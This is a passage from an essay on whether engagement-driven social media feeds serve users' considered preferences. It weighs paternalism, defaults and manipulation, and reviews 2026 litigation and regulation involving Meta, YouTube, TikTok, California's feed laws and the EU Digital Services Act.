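Lost sleep and distraction are also the main harms in the viewer's case, so a general standard of welfare is least clear where people disagree about feeds. It works better as a minimum standard. Few people would object to a rule against sending a girl with an eating disorder one weight-loss video after another, even if she asks for them. But that kind of rule can't be used to decide whether the documentary should rank above the clips.

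### Overriding, steering and keeping someone to her plan

Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good. An engagement feed isn't paternalistic, because it steers users for the company's benefit. A platform can therefore reject paternalism and still steer its users.

Mill allowed an exception for a man about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. A passer-by may pull him back, since he wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If he knows about the danger and goes ahead, Mill would only warn him. A viewer who thinks she will watch for five minutes is a little like the man who doesn't know, and a suitable warning is to tell her that her visits usually last an hour. If she reads it and happily carries on, Mill's argument gives nobody grounds to close the app. The woman who wishes every night that she had stopped is different from both, because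 she knows the danger and says she doesn't want to keep watching.

*Overriding a choice* removes the option. California's Assembly Bill 1709 does this for users under 16 by barring platforms from giving them personalised feeds or autoplay, regardless of their parents' wishes. In the suit described by the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026), TikTok's lawyers imagine a mother who has linked her account to her fifteen-year-old's, set a 30-minute daily limit, and decided that a feed introducing her daughter to new musicians and science educators is fine. Her preference is highly deliberative, and the law overrides it. An override needs good evidence that a feature is bad for nearly everyone the override covers, or so bad for some of them that the others should give it up.

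*Changing a default* needs less evidence, because people it doesn't suit can change it back. If autoplay is off until the viewer turns it on, the contented woman has to tap once to get it back. But the woman who regrets her evenings can do the same at 10 p.m., when she is most likely to want to. A default that is easy to change therefore mostly helps people who have no strong feelings about autoplay, and may do little for those with the worst self-control.

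How hard a setting is to change matters more than whether it is called a default. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by a group of American states that its platforms harmed young people. According to the Los Angeles Times, it agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, who can turn it off only with a parent's permission. The limit is a default for parents, who can allow it to be turned off, but an override for a teenager whose parents refuse.

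*Helping someone keep her own plan* looks the least paternalistic, since she asked for the help. If the viewer tells the app at noon to block clips that night, the app enforces her own instruction. But it still refuses an adult what she wants at 10 p.m., and an unbreakable block does so even when she has a good reason, such as needing a distraction from bad news.

A delay can counter present bias without overruling the viewer. In the earlier example, she planned at noon to stop, but reversed her plan in the evening because the clips were then immediate. Suppose the app makes her wait before it plays any more clips. If the wait is long enough for the clips to count as future again, her calculation is the same as it was at noon, and she goes to bed. If she has had bad news and the clips are worth 12 to her that night instead of 6, with tiredness counting 10 against them, she gets 0.5 × (12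 − 10) = +1 and waits for them. The model doesn't specify how long "now" lasts, so someone would have to find out by experiment whether the wait should be two minutes or twenty. And a delay she never asked for would be another way of steering her.

### Does somebody have to choose for people who don't?

Very few users use the controls they already have. Some people conclude that a designer must choose a default for everyone else, and might as well choose what people would endorse on reflection.

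The choice of default can matter more than how many people use the controls. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users would prefer, on reflection, a feed that pauses after an hour, that the other 400 would prefer one that never pauses, and that only 3% of those with the wrong setting ever change it. An endless default would leave 582 people with a setting they wouldn't choose, compared with 388 if the pause were the default. Switching the default to the pause would therefore leave 194 fewer people with the wrong setting, while keeping the endless default and doubling the share who change it would help only 18.

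People aren't always so passive, however. When Meta's setting for hiding like counts was on by default, about 65% of users must have turned it off. People may ignore a control they have never noticed but still act quickly when a default annoys them. Brown also points out that the evidence of low use comes from existing controls, such as "see fewer posts like this". It doesn't show that people would ignore an assistant they could talk to, though they might.

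The second part of the argument doesn't follow from the first. A platform that needs a default could ask each new user to choose, or use whatever most people pick after trying both versions for a week. It could also use a chronological feed, though this isn't neutral either, since it favours accounts that post often. Designers can't avoid responsibility for the default's effects, since there has to be one, but that doesn't mean they know what users would endorse. The example assumed the figure of 600, which a real platform would have to find out. The 400 would still be entitled to an easy way back to the endless feed.

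### Do feeds manipulate people?

Some critics think the main problem with feeds is that their influence is hidden. Brown says that Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, as well as Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, consider platforms built on recommenders fundamentally manipulative. On this account, manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends, and it wrongs them because they can't recognise the resulting decisions as their own.

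The leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people feel like failures fits this definition well, at least if the company used the information to sell advertisements. An ordinary feed fits less well. The viewer knows that the app is designed to keep her watching, though not which of her habits it has learned to exploit. The algorithm has no goals of its own, and its engineers may never have set out to exploit tiredness. Critics can reply that the company chose to reward watching time and kept doing so after it saw the effect. That makes the company responsible, but foreseeing a side effect isn't quite the same as planning it, as a manipulator does.

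The definition also misses part of the complaint. Suppose the app told the viewer exactly how autoplay works on her and she kept swiping anyway. The influence would no longer be hidden, but she would regret the evening just as much. Schuster and Lazar's objection, as Brown reports it, doesn't depend on secrecy. They describe someone who falls for headlines about what a 1990s star looks like now, but who cares about being productive and well informed and would rather not be the kind of person who clicks on them. The problem is that the feed directs her attention through a tendency she doesn't endorse. This objection applies to the viewer who regrets her evening, but not to the contented viewer who watches the same clips.

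Secrecy matters even when a platform is trying to help. A platform that quietly ranked documentaries higher for the viewer's own good would also be influencing her in a way she couldn't see. It may fall outside the definition if it acts for her ends and not its own, but she couldn't check whose ends it was serving.

Turning the idea of manipulation into law has proved difficult. California's design code restricts "dark patterns", which CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction* describes as interfaces that subvert or impair users' autonomy, decision-making or choice. This is close to the philosophers' concern, but the appeals court agreed that the restriction on using such patterns to collect children's data was too vague to enforce.

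### Can a company paid for attention be the judge?

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a well-meaning platform can misread its users. A platform that sells advertising also has a financial reason not to check whether it is doing so. In the earlier example, if each item brings in one cent of advertising, a visit to the feed with no moreishness earns 5 cents and a visit to a very moreish one earns 9, though the second visit is worth much less to the viewer. The better feed earns as much only if people visit it at least 1.8 times as often. That could happen over several years, as people give up the feed that wastes their time. But when Meta tested ranking videos by users' predicted intention to return, how often people visited barely changed.

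Subscriptions weaken the incentive but don't remove it. A company that charges by the month earns nothing extra from each additional item. But Netflix sells subscriptions, and Neil Hunt still described whether people were watching as its key measure.

A company has more to lose by restraining its app when users can switch to a rival. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that part of Meta's payment under the August settlement, which could reach about $17 billion, depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting specified measures and making matching payments. Meta urged both to join, and neither did. The condition and Meta's appeal are what one would expect if a company that is alone in limiting teenagers' time on its app loses them to competitors, but also if Meta simply wanted its competitors to bear the same costs.

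There are good reasons to distrust a platform's own account of what its users want on reflection. The platform writes the survey question, decides how much weight the answers get, and sees the effect on revenue before outsiders see anything. It could still be allowed to study what users want, but outsiders could draw the sample, put the question to users some days after a session, and publish the results alongside time spent. That would make it harder for the platform to keep only the questions with convenient answers.

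Middleware would take the decision away from the company altogether, but whoever supplied the new filter would still need money and a source of information. A supplier funded by advertising would have the same incentive as the company, and one that saw only what people click would have the same trouble telling what they want. An attention guardian raises these worries more strongly, because it would know more about a person than any single feed does, and the company that built it into her phone could have its own products to promote.

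### A jury in Los Angeles

Courts and regulators have begun to answer some of these questions, though usually in other terms. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a woman of 20, who said that her addiction to social media began in childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. According to Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future*, hers is the first of about 1,600 consolidated cases, and lawyers treat it as a test of how juries will react to the rest.

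Section 230 usually protects American platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers concentrated on design. KIRO 7's *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* reports their argument that features such as autoplay lead to longer and less intentional use. The argument resembles the distinction between moreishness and value, but the jury had to decide whether the design harmed one particular person, not whether it served users in general. A finding of negligence also doesn't establish which ranking a platform should have used.

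In June, the trial judge refused the companies' requests for a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, as the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported, and YouTube followed within a week. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. No ruling on either appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

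### What the European Commission wants TikTok to change

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the act, preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Commission's concern that infinite scroll rewards people with new content and pushes them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this account of its platform categorically false.

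A further preliminary finding on 6 November bears more directly on preferences. It concerns the repeated recommendation of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The finding echoes two Amnesty International studies, which documented how TikTok can lead children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*).

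TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the Commission thinks it may have little effect. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission found the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their express requests to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal.

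That comes close to a legal instruction to put stated preferences above revealed ones. It would remove a signal that can't distinguish enjoyment from hate-watching or from a conversation with a spouse. But many users never state a preference, so their recommendations would have to rely on other evidence, such as likes, which are also engagement. An explicit preference also isn't always a deliberative one. A person with an eating disorder may ask for more videos about losing weight. To protect her, the Commission has to rely on its concern for mental health rather than on her stated preference.

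Reports up to mid-November still described both findings as preliminary, and TikTok may respond before the Commission decides. TikTok denies the November findings as well, saying in a statement to Reuters, quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, that they distort how its platform works. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. That would be up to about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in 2025.

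### Is a personalised feed a mirror?

California's Senate Bill 976 bars platforms from sending minors feeds personalised from their past behaviour unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what to show people is expression, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the case continues. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him describing such a feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

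Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive, as when a platform makes a value judgement by banning content about self-harm. But he reasoned that a platform recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because anyone running the company thinks cats are good.

The mirror is only partly right as a description of recommenders. The word "perceived" matters in his sentence because a feed can reflect what the viewer does without reflecting what she wants. In its October brief to the appeals court, quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), the state calls personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and doesn't argue that they faithfully show children their interests. People at the company also choose the weights in the value model, and a penalty for clickbait looks much like the moderation that Davila regards as expressive.

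By his reasoning, a platform that tries to serve deliberative preferences by predicting how the viewer would answer a survey would presumably still be a mirror, because it is still predicting. But somebody has to decide how much her answers should count relative to her viewing time, and that is closer to a judgement about what is worth watching. Oddly, a platform that made more such judgements might then have a better claim to be expressing something.

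Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that Davila refused again later in August to suspend the law during the companies' appeal. Meta then told the appeals court that without relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). Meta had reason to exaggerate because it was seeking an emergency order, but the claim suggests how much of its business depends on personalisation. The appeals court will probably hear arguments in spring 2027.

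Google, Meta and TikTok sued separately in November over Assembly Bill 1709, the stricter law for under-16s. *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* (Atkins, 2026) reports that California's lawyers told a judge on 3 December that the state would not voluntarily delay enforcement. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times.

According to IBTimes UK's summary, the newer law defines an addictive feed as any feed that uses information associated with the user or her device to select or prioritise users' posts. Unless there is an exception, that could include a feed built entirely from a teenager's own considered requests, which the law would then treat the same as one that exploits her tiredness.

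### Is it addiction?

Much of this law is based on the assumption that feeds are addictive, which some psychologists doubt. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, on the disagreement among researchers. Some think compulsive use shares enough features with recognised addictions, such as loss of control and continued use despite harm, to justify the diagnosis. Others object that the evidence is self-reported, that findings haven't been replicated, and that many heavy users show no real impairment unless they already had other problems.

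Nesi herself thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously damages their lives, but not for the vast majority. She thinks keeping the term narrow strengthens the case against platforms, because calling ordinary use an addiction shifts attention from how companies design their products to what is wrong with the user. The article's author, Mike Masnick, goes further and argues that broad bans and lawsuits harm many young people whom social media helps.

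These doubts weaken laws and lawsuits that depend on addiction being widespread, but they weaken the claim that people watch more than they would choose to less. The screen-time experiment found evidence of self-control problems among ordinary users without diagnosing anybody, and participants mostly wanted to cut down, not quit. A viewer can lose half an hour of sleep every night to clips without being close to addicted. Whether that loss justifies a law is a fair question, and it is easy to overlook when people use the word "addictive".

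### Why rules for minors don't settle the case of adults

A law that takes a choice away from a fourteen-year-old can give it to a parent, as Senate Bill 976 does, but an adult has no one in that position. The usual justification doesn't apply to adults either. Josh Lowenthal, who introduced Assembly Bill 1709, says that autoplay and similar features aren't appropriate for the developing brain. Adults also lose more time to feeds than they intend, some of them far more. But we let adults make worse mistakes about drink, money and marriage, and anyone who wants to treat feeds differently has to explain why.

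Free speech concerns users as well as platforms. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief in which the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other organisations argue that Senate Bill 976 violates teenagers' own right to receive what other users say. If teenagers have such a right, adults surely do. Davila's comparison with a mirror doesn't depend on the user's age, so if it survives the appeal, it could weaken the companies' objections to rules about adults' feeds, but it wouldn't address the objection of an adult who says she wants the recommendations.

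Laws for minors also affect adults, because a platform can't treat children differently until it knows which users are children. Silberling quotes Rindala Alajaji of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who objects that Assembly Bill 1709 forces platforms to collect more information from every user and makes it harder to stay anonymous. The European Commission addresses adults more directly. Its November findings mention "vulnerable adults and minors", and it wants changes to the design of the feed itself. Platforms wouldn't have to check anyone's age to decide who gets protection, but the feed would also change for people who were content with it.

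A legislature could instead apply California's default to adults, so that personalisation stays off until the user herself consents. Its effect would depend on how she consents. If one tap is enough, the woman who regrets her evenings can consent at nine o'clock, with the first clip a moment away. Requiring consent a day ahead would protect her plan better, but it would also make the contented woman wait a day for something she has already thought about and wants.
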